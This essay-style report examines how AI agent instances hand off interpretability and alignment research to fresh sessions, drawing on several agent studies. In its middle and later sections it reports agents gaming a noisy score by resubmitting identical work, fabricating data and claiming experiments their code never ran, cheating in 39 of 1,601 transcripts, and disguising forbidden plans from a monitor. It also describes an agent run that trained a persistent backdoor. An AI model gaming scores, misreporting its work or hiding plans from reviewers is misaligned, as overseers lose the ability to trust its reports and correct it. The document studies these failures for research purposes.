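The main support for this premise is Goodfire's observation, described earlier, that researchers rely on a lot of context that nobody writes down. The company doubts that an AGENTS.md file, which gives a coding agent standing instructions for a project, could ever supply that context. Some of what a researcher knows is also hard to put into words, such as when to accept a null result and how suspicious to be of a result that looks too good.

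A new instance that takes over an investigation from another instance of the same model has had the same training, so it has the same general sense of when a result looks suspicious. It lacks only what the old instance learned during its run, and it may rediscover some of that.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from Arcadia Impact, describes a team of Claude agents that had to gather evidence that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions. As their main evidence, the agents calculated the share of code changes in Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, that came from Claude. When the researchers repeated the run with a different Claude model, the new agents came up with the same measure without anyone suggesting it.

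Goodfire's researchers also found that agents can often do without much shared history. Several agents building the same software feature waste effort or break each other's code, but on an open research question they typically take different approaches, and one useful insight justifies running all of them. Goodfire counts agreement between the agents as replication, but the Arcadia rerun is a reason for caution, since instances of similar models may agree because they share habits. Running follow-up experiments in parallel also makes handover easier, because each new instance only needs to know about the experiment it follows up.

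In an early test, Goodfire gave its agent example code for Evo 2 (a model trained on DNA), a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. The agent found a feature that is active on ribosomal RNA, which researchers had already reported in the Evo 2 preprint. It did this without access to the team's discussions, though it may have remembered the preprint from its training.

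### Findings lost in long runs

A long-running worker can lose track of its own earlier work too. The feature-labelling agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built sometimes ran for 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, or up to about 260,000 words. Early findings got buried, and the agent gave more weight to its latest observations when it wrote the final explanation. This helps explain why it sometimes replaced a correct explanation with a worse one. It also tended to keep refining a bad hypothesis when it should have started again.

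The researchers gave the agent one tool for saving observations during a run and another for retrieving them before writing the explanation. Using these tools improved the result consistently, though the researchers don't say by how much. Notes therefore helped even the instance that had written them. As the previous section described, Anthropic's auditing agents also fixated on early ideas and had trouble keeping track of long investigations.

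A restart can break an agent's bad habit, but the fresh instance faces the same incentives as its predecessor. In the Arcadia rerun, agents kept resubmitting identical work, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One of them restarted with a fresh context, stopped doing this and began collecting data from an online forum for alignment research. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to chasing the score.

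These problems also weaken the earlier suggestion that a laboratory could simply pass on the whole transcript. A new instance that reads 350,000 tokens may overlook the same early findings as the old one. Slack's *Managing context in long run agentic applications* describes security investigations that take hundreds of model requests and produce megabytes of output, and warns that answers can get worse as an agent approaches its context limit. Slack's engineers therefore give each agent a view of the investigation tailored to its role. The article describes this design without testing it, but the same approach would suit an interpretability handover. The new instance could read a short note first and search the full transcript when it needs a detail.

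### A relay of fresh sessions

Researchers tried relays with people before language models could do this work. In the late 2010s, the nonprofit Ought studied factored cognition, in which workers try to solve a hard problem together while each sees only a small part of it. In one version, each programmer spent about ten minutes on a coding problem, then passed the unfinished code and some notes to the next. Such experiments are an imperfect guide to AI relays because successive programmers have different skills and habits, unlike successive instances of one model.

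Anthropic ran a much longer relay with AI agents in 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and posted the result and its code to a shared forum. It then started again in a fresh session. A memory file listed the methods it had tried and their scores, and a leaderboard ranked the methods of all five agents.

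For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.9, the method has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across several benchmarks. For the same ordinary average, the geometric mean is lower when progress is uneven. Fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3.

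The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. On deception, the best method closed 82% in the main run, and Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs. The main deception run produced 163 methods, so each agent averaged about 33 fresh sessions. A run lasted at most 48 hours, so a session averaged at most about an hour and a half.

The earlier illustration, in which each handover has a 95% chance of preserving everything the next instance needs, is too pessimistic for this kind of work. At that rate, a chain of 33 sessions would have only a 19% chance of getting through all its handovers intact, yet the agents' best scores climbed steadily over the run. An instance that has lost something can begin again from the best code on the leaderboard, so a poor handover wastes some time but doesn't end the search.

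Chen and colleagues did not design the study to measure what is lost in a handover. They tested other parts of their system by removing them, but kept the fresh sessions. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they had the forum and 17.1% when they didn't. Without internet access, they closed 29.4% with a prepared literature review and 20.7% without one. Both differences suggest that written records help, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than either difference. The study is good evidence that a relay of fresh sessions can make progress on a task like this, but it doesn't show whether one long session would have done better.

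### How agents find each other's results

An earlier Anthropic study, from April 2026, compared ways of sharing records. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained model − weak model) / (best possible − weak model).

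If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.75. Two researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of adjusting existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. When the researchers adapted one of the agents' top methods for Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

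Each agent worked separately but could post findings to a forum and upload its code for the others. The researchers tried three ways of giving agents access to the findings: a keyword search, a remote search tool for agents, and a copy of every finding in each agent's own workspace. The local copies worked best. Agents could browse them and come across something unexpected, whereas with either kind of search they mostly typed keywords and found only what they already knew to look for.

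A new instance taking over an interpretability investigation often doesn't know which old result will turn out to be relevant. If it is puzzled by an S-inhibition head, it might never search for a failed experiment on the duplicate-token heads, but it could notice the experiment while looking through a folder.

The record also has to show how each outcome was produced. Wen and colleagues describe an idea that scores badly because its gradients explode during training. A search program given only the score might abandon the whole direction, but a language model that reads the training logs can find the cause, change the settings and try again. Similarly, a patching run in interpretability may show no effect because it targeted the wrong token position. If the note records only "no effect", the next instance will probably drop the hypothesis.

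The same study suggests that work can be divided too finely. The agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding, testing, training and analysing. Without that sequence, they ran small experiments to check an idea before committing to full training. They did much worse when Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed, and agents committed to them could not change course after early bad results.

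The evidence that prescribed workflows do harm is fairly weak. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as a clear finding, but the full report bases it on development logs that the team had not validated at full scale. The agents in the August study followed a fairly fixed cycle in every session and still made steady progress, though they used a newer model and worked on a different task. If the finding is right, it counts only against narrow instructions. A laboratory could still keep sessions short by telling a new instance to continue the investigation for an hour and letting it choose the next experiment.

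Shared records may also make agents converge on similar ideas. In the April study, agents without distinct starting points soon converged on a few ideas, while vague but different starting points kept them from converging and led to better results. In August, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks. The team began with a wider range of methods than teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better. Agents could read each other's findings in both studies, so neither shows whether the sharing caused the convergence.

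### Work without a score

Both Anthropic studies used tasks with a numerical score, which makes handover much easier. A new instance can take the highest-scoring code and try to improve it without understanding why it works. Anthropic chose the April problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems don't have one. Anthropic didn't ask the agents in either study to explain how a network produces an output.

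Some interpretability work can be scored. For example, an instance looking for a circuit can start with the most faithful one found so far and try to make it smaller. But as earlier sections described, a circuit can score well without working the way the model does. If each instance passes on only the best-scoring circuit, it would also pass on any such error, and later instances would build on it.

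Even in the August study, a higher score was not always a real improvement. Chen and colleagues used Petri, the auditing agent from the previous section, to test four of the deception methods in open-ended conversations. Petri rated the untrained model 7.5 out of 10 for dishonesty, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winning method 5.7. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error, so Petri detected no improvement from the middle of the leaderboard to the top.

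Most explanations of what a component does have no such score. A laboratory could have a language model judge each explanation, but the Arcadia agents that kept resubmitting identical work were responding to this kind of score. They were asked to improve a blog post and noticed that the judges gave the same text different scores. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers intervened several times during the first run, but the agents went back to resubmitting each time. They may have behaved worse because the task told them which conclusion to argue for.

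But a relay might not need a score. In another Arcadia run, agents had to train a model to have a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. Their methods reached the top of the scoring scale almost immediately. The agents then invented harder tests, shared their findings through a common code repository, and ended with a correct and useful result. The researchers consider this by far the most successful of their three case studies, and a repeat run went much the same way. This is encouraging for interpretability, although the agents could still check any method by attacking the backdoor and seeing whether it survived, and an explanation of a head is harder to test so directly.

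### Records of experiments that nobody ran

A handover note is only useful if it is true. In *MechEvalAgent*, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) examined AI agents' reports on their own interpretability research, including a replication of the Mary-and-John circuit and an open-ended study of how a language model represents sarcasm. In some reports, the agents claimed ablation studies that their code did not contain. In others, they claimed to have established a cause with checks that could not do so. Tan gives an example in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, from a task like the Mary-and-John one. The agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had been given, and ran no experiment on the model.

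Goodfire saw similar problems. Its agents described an F1 score of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, as "meaningful signal". They also emphasised the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result, and made up data when they could not download the real dataset. An agent that makes such an error during a long run still has the original output in its context and may notice the error later, but a new instance that receives only the words "meaningful signal" has no reason to doubt them.

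Bai and colleagues propose that every research agent should hand in its plans and how they changed, its code, an explanation of how to run the code, and a report. They want the record to include detours, which people usually leave out of papers, because these show how the agent revised its hypotheses. In one of their checks, the same model tries to reproduce the results in a new session without seeing the report. This is close to a handover test, since building on a result would be unwise if a new instance can't reproduce it from the plan and code. But the check only repeats finished work, and continuing an unfinished investigation also requires choosing what to do next.

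The checker can go wrong too. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reports a risk during development that the evaluating agents might change the files they were supposed to evaluate. The team restricted access to those files and had a separate agent verify the replication results in case the first had invented them.

Chen and colleagues also checked records before each experiment. An agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training, and could not change the paper after seeing the result. One monitor looked for rule-breaking in the code. Another compared the code with the paper, and rejected the method if they differed or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. An interpretability laboratory could similarly require each instance to record what it expects an intervention to do before running it.

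Even with these checks, a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts. In eight of the 1,601 (about 0.5%), the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. At that rate, if sessions were independent, a chain of twelve would have about a 6% chance of containing at least one such attempt. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard, but a false claim might survive much longer where there is no score.

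Even an honest record can be hard to use. Arcadia's researchers found that agents' language became harder to understand over a run. One title late in a run began "Held-out data point: meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". A new instance might repeat such terms without knowing exactly what they mean, and a human supervisor may be unable to check the note at all. Goodfire's agents often left several near-identical scripts with names such as "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py", so a successor could not easily tell which had produced the result. Goodfire now has its agents use notebooks, which keep the code, results and explanation together in one file with a date and a descriptive name.

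### A half-finished circuit study

Suppose an instance is investigating the Mary-and-John behaviour in GPT-2 small, and nobody has published the circuit. It has found the name movers, then the four S-inhibition heads that affect where the name movers attend. It has to stop before working out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The table shows what its note should contain.

| Contents of the note | Example | Risk if it is missing |
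|---|---|---|
| The question and the measure | What do heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 pass on? Score of "Mary" minus score of "John" at the word "to" | The next instance uses another measure and cannot compare results |
| The exact intervention | Path patching with three-name sentences, and a list of what stays fixed | Later results differ for reasons unrelated to the heads |
| Every measurement, sentence by sentence | The effects of all 144 heads on the output and 120 heads on the name movers' queries | Nobody can look for patterns that the averages hide |
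| The status of each claim | Tested: the name movers copy names. Untested: the S-inhibition heads pass on the name "John" | A guess becomes an accepted fact |
| Failed attempts and the reasons | Averages from ordinary sentences still show that some name was repeated | The next instance repeats the mistake |
| What nobody has tested | The MLP layers, and groups of heads removed together | Silence looks like a negative result |
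| A prediction for the next experiment | If only the name matters, changing the position of "John" should have no effect | Any result can seem to fit |
| The code version and one result to reproduce | The effect of patching head 9.9 | An error in the setup goes unnoticed |

Some of these omissions would be quick to repair. Repeating the 264 measurements in the two searches would take 22 minutes at the five seconds per experiment assumed earlier, so a new instance could rerun both searches instead of trusting the note. On a very large model, rerunning them would take a lot of compute, and saving the raw measurements would matter more.

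The failed attempt is harder to recover. If the note specifies the three-name sentences but not the reason for them, a new instance might compute its averages from ordinary Mary-and-John sentences because they are easier to generate. The code would run without errors, and the instance would reach the same wrong conclusion that Wang and colleagues' early results had suggested, that the duplicate-token and induction heads don't matter.

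The note would probably also leave out vague suspicions. The first instance might have noticed that the S-inhibition heads behave slightly differently when the names appear in the other order, but not thought it important enough to write down. That observation could lead to the idea that the heads pass on a position as well as a name. A successor could find the pattern again in the sentence-by-sentence results, but only if it thought to sort the sentences by the order of the names. A laboratory could ask each instance to list anything odd it has not explained, however minor, before it stops.

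A handoff note can't include anything the first instance failed to discover, such as the backup name movers. But a single long-running worker would overlook them too, and the standing rule suggested earlier, to remove each group of heads and search again, would help in both cases.

After writing the note, the old instance could wait while the new one reads it, proposes the next experiment and asks questions. If the new instance proposes patching with ordinary sentences, the old one can explain why that failed and add the reason to the note. This takes a few minutes and tests the note while the old instance can still correct it.

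A laboratory could also measure directly how much a handover harms an investigation. It could stop several investigations of unpublished circuits halfway, then continue each one separately with the original instance, with a fresh instance that has only the note, and with a fresh instance that also has the full transcript. If the instances with only the note do worse, comparing their mistakes with the transcripts would show which missing details mattered.
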